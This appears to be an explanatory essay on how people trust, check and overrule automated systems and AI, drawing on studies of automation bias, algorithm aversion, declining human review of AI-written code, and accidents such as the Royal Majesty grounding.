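Generalising more from algorithms than from people can be sensible, because two copies of the same program share the same faults, while two clerks who do the same job may make different mistakes. If Arkansas and Kentucky had bought the same program, people in Kentucky would have good reason to worry. People go wrong when they assume a common cause without checking. They can also wrongly assume that two AI products are unrelated, because apps with different names may run on the same model.

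More recent studies of AI have found similar results but give different reasons for them. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in different settings and found that people generalised AI errors more broadly than comparable human errors, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and could not learn from its mistakes. This explanation is compatible with Longoni and colleagues', since people could think both that AI systems are alike and that their faults persist.

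Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, studied whether seeing one algorithm perform badly puts people off unrelated ones. Biswas and colleagues report that it did. Immoral behaviour may have a similar effect. In the first experiment of *The AI Double Standard* (2024), with 720 participants, immoral behaviour by a chatbot lowered people's moral opinion of chatbots in general. Immoral behaviour by a human assistant similarly lowered opinions of human assistants, but the two experiments together suggest that people judge AI more harshly as a group.

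Distrust may spread less easily from a person to a machine. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged a human expert who had help from AI. The expert's failure lowered trust in the expert but had no significant effect on trust in the AI. The study did not test whether the two effects differed, so this is weak evidence.

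People also carry their opinion of a single AI system from one task to another. Biswas and colleagues' simulated system was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. For every 10 points higher that participants estimated its accuracy at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher.

Biswas and colleagues' claim that a rational user would start afresh with each task seems too strict. Participants thought they were using the same system throughout and could not know in advance how its accuracy would vary, so its performance on one task was some evidence about the next, as with parts A and B. Carrying over a third of the difference is therefore not obviously a mistake.

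How much distrust people should carry over from one machine to another depends on the tasks. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a paper finding that people conclude too much from an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy. Participants in Madhavan and colleagues' study did much the same with aids that made mistakes on easy targets.

### Remedies and surveys

A bank would need to win back Anna and Ben in different ways. Ben needs to know what went wrong with this machine and whether someone has fixed it, which an advertisement about how reliable cash machines are would not tell him. Anna might find the advertisement relevant, if she believed it, but a notice about the repair could confirm her view that machines break.

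The bank should also find out the cause before it reassures anyone. If the contractor loaded several machines wrongly, Ben is right to be suspicious of the others, and the bank would mislead him by calling the error an isolated case. If the cause was confined to one machine, explaining this could stop his distrust from spreading. Similarly, Rice and colleagues recommend that pilots learn which automated systems depend on each other and which do not.

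Involving a person may reassure someone who distrusts algorithms as a class. In a study by Longoni and colleagues with 304 participants, people who had read about one algorithm's failure rated the likelihood of errors by a second algorithm at 5.4 out of 7. The rating was 4.3 when the second algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision. Having a person decide would not reassure someone who knew of a particular fault in the second algorithm, unless the person deciding could detect and correct it.

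The same distinction helps explain when surveys of attitudes to "AI" predict whether people will use a particular tool. Such surveys should predict use best when people know little about the tool and have to judge it by their view of AI as a whole. In another of Longoni and colleagues' studies, participants rated their discomfort with new technology from 1 to 5 before reading about a failure. Those who scored above about 3.2 expected more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person. Below that score, there was no clear difference.

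General attitudes should predict use less well once people have used a tool themselves or know about a specific fault. Ben would say in a survey that he trusts cash machines and still avoid this one. Anna would say she distrusts them, but might use this one every week if her branch had closed.

Even a question about the right tool can miss much of what determines whether people will use it. Longoni and colleagues asked 201 people who were pregnant or had children under 18 whether they would apply for family benefits if they needed them. Those who had read about an algorithm's failure, and whose own state would also use an algorithm, were about one point less willing on a seven-point scale than those who had read about a person's failure and would deal with a person. Expected errors explained only about 30% of this difference. A survey meant to predict whether people will use a tool should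 therefore name the tool and the task, and ask what people would do instead.

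## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

A customer who counts the notes after every withdrawal and never finds one missing will probably count less carefully over the years, because each correct result makes the next count seem less worthwhile. Skipping a count also saves time immediately and seldom does any harm. If a machine makes one error in 1,000 uses, someone who skips 50 checks has a 95% chance that none of those withdrawals contained an error. If one did, they may never find out.

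People who stop checking spend the time on other tasks, which soon take up the attention that checking used to need. If the check is harder than counting notes, they also lose the skill to do it. A navigator who has followed a satellite display for years may be slow to work out a position any other way.

Researchers call people complacent when they check an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Missing a failure is not, on its own, proof of complacency.

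### Twenty minutes in a flight simulation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the best-known evidence, from two experiments with a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, 40 people did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers measured how many of those the participants noticed.

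The routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than those with changing reliability.

High reliability alone cannot explain this, because the constant-reliability group included participants whose routine was always poor. People may stop checking a machine once its behaviour becomes predictable, even if they expect it to fail often.

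The participants also spotted failures very well when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They missed failures when they had to steer and manage fuel at the same time, which suggests that those tasks drew their attention away from the automated one.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer model of how people perform when using automation. The model reproduces the decline in monitoring, the effect of varying the automation's reliability, and the improvement when operators get control back from time to time. But researchers already knew about these effects, so the model's success is only weak evidence that human attention works in the same way.

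Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. One reason may be that a very reliable machine hardly ever fails during practice.

### Following the aid and following its silence

People can also make mistakes by relying on an automated recommendation instead of other evidence, which researchers call automation bias. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the automation without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

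*Automation*, Skitka's final report on a research programme with Kathleen Mosier for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that indicated when and how to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid was sometimes wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

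The aid gave a correct prompt for 88 of 100 events, no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for six. The table shows the average number of events of each type that students handled correctly. The last figure for wrong instructions is calculated from the others.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
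| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | About 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it did not flag, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. The rows are not quite comparable, because any response counted as noticing an unflagged event, while the 88 ordinary events required the right response. But the comparison between the two groups is fair, since they faced the same events.

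These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who thought it failed more often made fewer errors, and those who felt it had relieved them of responsibility made more.

A second experiment tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Pairs made as many errors as individuals, perhaps partly because the second student had to do multiplication problems as well as monitor. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no difference, nor did showing the word "verify" with each instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error to students in advance reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors.

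### A shared root in attention

Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency, which seems to be a failure to look, overlaps with automation bias, which seems to be a failure to weigh the evidence properly. They argue that attention is central to both.

This is easy to see in omission errors. A student who missed a gauge because the aid gave no alert was in much the same position as a participant in the 1993 simulation who missed a malfunction because the automated routine failed to detect it. Both were busy with something else and had no prompt to look.

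The cause of commission errors is less obvious, because the aid at least tells the student which gauge to look at. But every student with the aid later remembered that the gauges were accurate, so students who noticed the conflict between aid and gauge and weighed the evidence should have gone with the gauge. More likely, the aid's instruction seemed to settle the matter, and they pressed the button without looking at the gauge, or looked without taking in what it showed.

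Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that training cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results are a little more encouraging, since the explanation removed about a third of the commission errors. It may have helped more with these than with omission errors because a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to remember the explanation, which they don't get when the machine fails to alert them.

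### The *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot took the ship's position from a GPS (satellite navigation) receiver and corrected for wind and current. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), reconstructs what happened next.

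About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. It chirped for one second and then showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on its small screen. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check for that mark.

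Wind and sea slowly pushed the ship off course. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The receiver had been in the wrong mode for about 33 hours, longer than the 24 hours that Lee and See give.

The officers read coordinates from the receiver every hour to plot the ship's position on a chart. They all knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them. They also had other evidence that the ship was in the wrong place.

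| Evidence | What the officers did with it |
|---|---|
| A Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio stations on land | The second officer used it only as a backup in case the GPS failed. |
| An alarm for shallow water | Someone had left it at 0 metres instead of the usual 3. At 3 metres it might have sounded 40 minutes before the grounding. |
| The buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes | The chief officer saw a different buoy on the radar and assumed it was this one. |
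| The next buoy | The second officer never saw it, but told the ship's master that he had. |
| Red lights on Nantucket, and blue and white water ahead | The lookouts reported them, and the second officer took no action. |

The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, since the GPS position was wrong by at least 15 miles a few hours later. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

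The checks the crew did make could not have revealed the error. The hourly positions on the chart came from the GPS receiver, so they always agreed with it. The autopilot had an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations used the same speed and heading, so the alarm did not sound. The master visited the bridge several times and looked at the chart and the electronic map, but both showed the same wrong position.

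Inattention explains well why the letters went unnoticed, but it doesn't explain everything the second officer did. He noticed that the buoy was missing but dismissed it, saying later that the GPS showed the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. He had considered the evidence and trusted the automation too much. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation and the second officer's failure to act, but also the cruise line's training and the design of the equipment.

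### Bainbridge: the task left over

Twelve years before the grounding, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that factories often made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention to a steady process, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* did this with their coordinates.

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who distrust human operators automate whatever they can and leave people with the remaining tasks, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to both.

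Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and people will not watch it closely if it has worked for years. Operators also have trouble judging a computer's decisions as it makes them. If the company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than people, operators have no obvious standard for overruling it.

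Taking over is difficult because skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, but after a long period of only monitoring, they may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced operator does. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it.

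Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time depended on skills their operators had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. The most successful systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

Bainbridge argued from earlier research that monitoring for rare faults is "humanly impossible", which may be too strong. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored efficiently when they had nothing else to do, although the sessions lasted 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought people could manage. Boredom and overload can probably each cause people to stop monitoring well. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, on a calm sea in clear weather, had more reason to be bored than overloaded.

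### Checking code written by AI

Programmers who use AI coding agents now have a job much like the one Bainbridge described, since the agent writes the code and they have to judge it. Their work also leaves better records than most chatbot conversations, because a programmer usually submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague can comment on and approve before it becomes part of the program. Researchers can therefore compare how programmers say they check code with what they actually do.

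*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) collected accounts from developers, who described more and larger pull requests, poorer code, pressure to be productive and people who submitted code carelessly. These problems could tire reviewers and lead them to review superficially or not at all. One company, StrongDM, goes further and instructs its agents that humans must not review the code. Such accounts help explain why people check less, but they are a poor measure of how much checking has declined.

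*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined code review at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. It covered 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

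Reviewers checked a smaller share of the code because there was much more of it, not because they had become lazier. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

The reviewers also didn't seem to trust AI's code more than their colleagues' code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to receive a human review, and they took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval and merging. The company also began to approve some changes automatically, so part of the decline came from a management decision.

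Evidence from public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, is less clear. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) by AI agents received no review. But many of those projects may review few pull requests of any kind. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, 29% of the agents' requests received no review, compared with 35% of the humans'.

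Many of these reviews came from other AI systems. If we count only pull requests that a human helped to review, the shares are almost equal, at 30% for agents' work and 31% for humans' work. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2% on humans' work. Some of what looks like human checking was therefore people giving instructions to an AI.

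*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied public projects for AI research and development. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Rates were lowest for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. The rate for their work fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

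### Is it sensible to check less?

One could argue that people should check less as machines improve, and that these findings mostly show them doing so. The totals in Skitka's first experiment support this. Students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses on the events it handled correctly and lost about six on the others. If all mistakes were equally serious, the students were better off with the aid, despite their poor checking. They would have been worse off only if mistakes on the events where the aid failed were more than about 1.8 times as serious as other mistakes.

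But they could have done even better. They believed that the aid missed nearly one event in five, so they had good reason to keep looking at the gauges. If they had neglected the gauges to concentrate on something more valuable, their tracking should have improved, but it was not significantly better than that of students without the aid.

The reply also cannot easily explain one result of the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. People with a consistently poor routine noticed few of its failures, even though their checks were the most likely to find one. The reply can explain why people paid more attention to a routine whose reliability kept changing, since they had more to learn from each check.

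The reply is weakest for the *Royal Majesty*. The NTSB thought that three and a half years of reliable GPS may have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source. If the ship made one cruise a week, it made about 180 cruises in that time. By the rule of three, 180 cruises without a failure show only that the failure rate was probably below 1 in 60 cruises. With $7 million at stake, that was far too little evidence to justify dropping such an easy check.

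The evidence from the software company better supports checking less. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, although lenient reviews should have let more faulty code through. The added automated reviews may have caught some of the errors that humans no longer looked for. However, programmers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and He and colleagues caution that the measure can miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

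The reply also leaves out that skipping one check can make a person less able to do the next. A programmer who approves a hundred AI-written changes without reading them may have no trouble with any of them. But when the next one breaks the program, someone has to repair code that nobody at the company has read.

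## When do people follow or reject a decision aid?

People sometimes rely on a machine too much, as programmers may do when they approve AI-written code without reading it. They also sometimes overrule a machine whose answers are better than their own. Both mistakes can happen with a decision aid, which recommends or ranks options while a person makes the decision. How often someone follows the aid is therefore a poor measure of how well they use it.

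### Scoring 100 decisions

Suppose a bank employee judges whether each of 100 cheques is genuine or forged, with help from a decision aid. Working alone, the employee would be right about 70. The aid is right about 85, and both are wrong about 5. The rest of the table is calculated from these invented figures.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
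| Employee wrong | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Because there are only two possible answers, the employee and the aid disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens with 35 cheques. An employee who always follows the aid scores 85. One who switches to the aid's answer only when it is right scores 95, the most that switching can achieve.

Now suppose the employee follows the aid in a random 80% of the disagreements. The score is

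60 + (0.8 × 25) + (0.2 × 10) = 82

The employee does better than they would alone but worse than if they always followed the aid. They overrule the aid seven times, and the aid is right in five of those cases.

A colleague also overrules the aid seven times, but the aid is wrong in six of those cases, so the colleague scores 60 + 24 + 6 = 90. Both people followed the aid equally often, but only the colleague improved on the aid's score. To do better than always following the aid, a person has to be right more than half the times they overrule it, which requires telling its errors from its successes.

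*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that scored people in this way and left out studies that measured only accuracy or agreement with the AI. It calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. The first employee under-relied in 5 of 25 cases (20%) and over-relied in 8 of 10 (80%). These rates add up to 100%, as they would for anyone who can't tell good advice from bad. The colleague's rates were 4% and 40%.

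To calculate these rates, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without help. In most of the experiments in the review, people therefore answered first and saw the advice afterwards. Answering first may encourage people to defend their answer, so the results may not apply to someone who sees the advice straight away.

### After seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people reject good advice. In the largest of its five studies, 1,036 people predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They had a few facts about each state, such as its population rank and number of major airports, and a statistical model used the same facts.

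Some participants first made ten practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Others saw ten of the model's forecasts, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own next forecast or the model's would determine their bonus. The table is based on counts from *Reproducing the original findings*, which reran the analysis and got the same results.

| What participants had seen | Participants | Chose the model |
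|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

The model's forecasts were off by about four ranks on average, and the participants' by about eight. Choosing the model would have earned participants an average bonus of $0.49, compared with $0.30 for using their own forecasts.

Participants who saw only the model's mistakes had some reason to avoid it, since they did not know how badly they would do themselves. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones saw the model do better. Despite having this comparison, they were generally less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform.

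People became less confident in a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes in all four studies that tested this. Seeing a human forecaster make larger mistakes reduced their confidence in the human in only one. Participants who were equally confident in both usually chose the human. Participants also said that algorithms were better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but that humans were better at learning from mistakes and noticing exceptions. People who believe this may expect an algorithm to keep making the same mistake but a person to learn from it.

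Other studies suggest that people do not always reject a machine after seeing it make errors. *Algorithm appreciation*, a paper discussed below, mentions a 1999 experiment in which people still preferred a computer system's advice after seeing it make mistakes. Biswas and colleagues found that people revised their opinion of an AI system too slowly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people abandon a machine after its first error. However, their participants estimated the system's accuracy, while people in the airline study had to choose between the model and their own judgment.

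### A small amount of control

If people avoid algorithms because they cannot step in when something looks wrong, letting them step in should make them more willing to use algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 2020) asked 288 people to predict students' percentile scores on a maths test. Participants knew that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, most of them had to choose between using the model and using only their own forecasts for all 20 students.

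When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose to use it, and they made smaller errors as a result.

A later study with 816 people varied how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. When participants could not change the forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. That rose to 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and to 68% when the limit was 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles makes little difference to a forecast that is typically wrong by 17.5, so people seem to have cared more about having some control than about how much they could change the forecast. Those allowed to adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only 5 on average.

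More freedom to change a model's forecasts did not always produce better ones. In the airline task, some participants could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with anything they liked. This made them more likely to choose the model (77% did, compared with 47% of participants who could not change it), but they performed no better. Many of their changes were large. Similarly, the bank employee might agree to use the aid and then overrule it on the wrong cheques.

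Part of the aversion may come from having to commit in advance. In the study of maths results, a fourth group saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it as they pleased. Their forecasts were about 8 percentiles from the model's, compared with about 19 for people who didn't see the model's forecasts. Most real decision aids also show advice one case at a time, and people may use such advice more than the all-or-nothing choice suggests.

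More recent evidence suggests that such remedies help less. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion, found that they worked on average, but the effect size was a modest 0.23.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite pattern. Their participants made an estimate, saw some advice and could then revise the estimate. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the advice:

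weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight is 0 if someone ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. If a person first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes the guess to 152, the weight is 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45.

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. All received the same advice, one pound below the true weight. The average weight on advice was 0.45 for those who thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. Advice from algorithms also had more influence when people predicted the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how one stranger would rate another as a date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to guess the dating result, and on average the researchers predicted that people would prefer human advice.

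These findings conflict less with those of Dietvorst and colleagues than the names "aversion" and "appreciation" suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and people in the airline study who had not seen the model make mistakes also chose it slightly more often than not.

The studies also differed in whose judgment they compared with the algorithm's. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly asked people to choose between a model and themselves, while Logg and colleagues mostly compared two outside advisers. People tend to discount anyone's advice in favour of their own opinion, so rejecting an algorithm can be a sign of overconfidence. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

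In another of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Seeing the model make mistakes still made them less likely to choose it, so overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation.

People who prefer algorithms may also follow them too little. Logg and colleagues gave advice to another 671 participants, telling some that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates and others that it came from one person chosen at random. An average of 314 guesses is usually far better than a single guess, so the first group should have adopted the advice almost completely, giving it a weight close to 1. The second group should have weighted the advice about equally with their own estimate, at around 0.5. The first group actually gave it a weight of 0.34, and the second 0.24. People gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but they fell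 further short of the weight it should have had.

### Which tasks, and compared with whom

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and do not think the task calls for personal treatment. The average preference was d = 0.27 where people favoured AI and d = 0.50 where they favoured humans.

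According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating when an artist made a painting. Raters judged how capable AI seemed at each task and how much personal treatment the task needed. Their judgements may not match what the participants in each study believed, so the findings are better evidence about tasks than about people's thinking.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) cites earlier studies with similar results, in which people were more averse to algorithms for subjective or emotional tasks, apparently because they thought algorithms would overlook individual circumstances. Participants in Logg and colleagues' dating experiment were predicting a stranger's taste, not having a date chosen for them, so its different result may not contradict these findings. Logg and colleagues also describe studies in which people looking for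 books, films and jokes for themselves relied more on friends than on recommendation systems.

Whether people prefer human advice to a computer's also depends on how the human is described. In a 2006 study, people imagining themselves as patients followed a recommendation for an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Preferring a doctor to an unfamiliar computer may be sensible, but it is little evidence that the same people would prefer an anonymous stranger to the computer. Logg and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone identical advice and changing only its label.

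People's preference for human or machine advice may also depend on whether they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it. It reports that the deciders strongly prefer human advice. This seems to contradict Logg and colleagues, whose participants also acted on the advice, but those participants were estimating quantities with a correct answer, and much of the advice consumers receive does not concern such quantities.

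In *Not all AI is created equal*, the consumer meta-analysis mentioned earlier, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found that aversion to AI depends on what researchers call it and what they ask it to do. They describe consumers' responses as changing rapidly, so an experiment from ten years ago may be a poor guide to how people treat a chatbot they now use every day. Most of the evidence is about what people said, since only about 15% of the effects measured behaviour.

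### Professionals and their own judgement

Experts know more than beginners, which could help them spot an aid's errors, but they are also more confident in their own answers. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public on four questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from people, as in the other experiments, while the professionals gave little weight to either.

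Both groups were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the public were more accurate when it came from an algorithm, because the professionals had largely ignored it. This comparison rests on only three forecasts. In one of them, the event happened after the advice had given it a 12% chance, so the result could easily have been different with other questions. The evidence that professionals discount advice is stronger, and the effect is not specific to machines. Logg and colleagues cite similar research in which experienced lawyers gave less weight to advice about a verdict than law students did.

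Doctors can make the opposite mistake, changing correct readings of medical images to match an AI's suggestions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2021 as evidence of this.

A comparison of doctors' accuracy with and without an aid can hide this. Suppose doctors read 80% of scans correctly on their own, whether or not the aid would be right about them. With the aid, they read 88% correctly when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. If the aid is right about nine scans in ten, their overall accuracy is

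(0.9 × 88%) + (0.1 × 40%) ≈ 83%

In this invented example, a trial that reported only the rise in accuracy from 80% to 83% would make the aid look mildly useful, without showing that the doctors' accuracy had halved on the scans where the aid was wrong. If a hospital used the aid on patients for whom it was wrong more than one time in six, the doctors would do better without it. A clinical trial should therefore report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect advice.

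There is less evidence of this kind about professionals than about the public. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

### Is it more common to follow too much or too little?

Gor and colleagues measured both errors among skilled people. In two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI agents. For one type of question, the team agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two of the agents, with explanations and confidence scores. The team then gave a final answer that counted towards its score.

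The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an agent picked at random from the two was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. In 81.2% of cases, the team or at least one agent started with the correct answer, so the teams did about as well as if they had always picked the best answer available. They occasionally found a correct answer that nobody had given at first.

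Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of opportunities to benefit from the AI and that it misled them in 1.7% of the cases in which their first answer was right. There were 998 opportunities, where the team's first answer was wrong or missing and an agent had the correct one, and teams did not switch in about 39 of them. Teams' first answer was right in 666 cases, and they gave it up in about 11.

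In many of the 666 cases, the AI could hardly have misled anyone. In 421 of them, the two agents agreed with each other and no team gave up its correct answer. Cases where the agents disagreed give a fairer comparison, because at least one agent must have been wrong. In those cases, the teams missed 6.2% of opportunities and were misled in 4.5%, so the gap is narrower. The exact rates are uncertain, because the two groups add up to 1,664 cases but the study reports only 1,440 answers of this type.

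The difference between confident and unsure teams is more informative than the overall rates.

| Team's view of its first answer | Missed a correct AI answer | Gave up its own correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 16.9% of 178 | 1.3% of 632 |
| Unsure, or no answer | 1.1% of 820 | 8.8% of 34 |

Teams that needed help usually had no answer they believed in, so they lost nothing by taking the AI's. This mostly explains why the overall rate of missed opportunities was low. Teams that were confident and wrong rejected a correct AI answer about one time in six. They were more likely to do so when one agent repeated their mistake. Of the 31 times one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team kept its wrong answer 20 times.

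Unsure teams had the opposite weakness, although 8.8% of 34 is only three cases. Strong teams tended to follow the AI too little and weak teams too much, which fits the same explanation.

The same players relied on AI too much when they had to decide in advance. On another type of question, the agents could answer for the team without asking, and the team lost points for a wrong answer. Teams could mute an agent to stop it. Gor and colleagues compared the timing of each muting with the best moment, which they worked out afterwards, and found that 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early ones missed the best moment by more, about ten questions in a round of twenty. Even so, eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by never muting.

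Gor and colleagues also cite a 2025 review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance overall, though this varied with the context. That is plausible for the usual experiment, in which people commit to an answer before they see the advice. It does not hold for people who are busy and have formed no opinion. The students in Skitka's flight simulation showed automation bias, usually following the aid even when it was wrong. Whether people already have an answer they believe in seems to be a better predictor of which error they make than whether they like machines.

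The balance between the two errors also changes as aids improve. The agents in the tournaments were right between 30% and 80% of the time and ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long overtaken. Suppose the bank replaces its aid with one that judges 95 cheques in 100 correctly, while the employee alone would still judge 70 correctly, including two that the new aid gets wrong. They now disagree on 29 cheques, and the aid is right on 27 of them. An employee who overrules the aid on three of those 29 will beat its score only if the three include both cheques it got wrong.

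## What happened when crews trusted or doubted automated weapons?

A bank employee who wrongly overrules a decision aid loses the bank money, but the bank can usually correct the mistake. Air defence crews must also decide whether to overrule a machine, but they may have only a minute to do so and can kill people if they are wrong. Two accidents often serve as examples of trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little. In 2003, US Army crews in Iraq followed their Patriot missile system when it classified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. In 1988, the crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner although their Aegis system had tracked it correctly. The first is a fairly good example, but the second is more doubtful.

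### The Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its computer classifies each object the radar detects by features such as its flight path and whether it answers an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, which prompts an aircraft's transponder to send a coded reply.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot battery's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, it launches a missile only if a person authorises it. In automatic mode, it launches unless a person stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system since the late 1970s.

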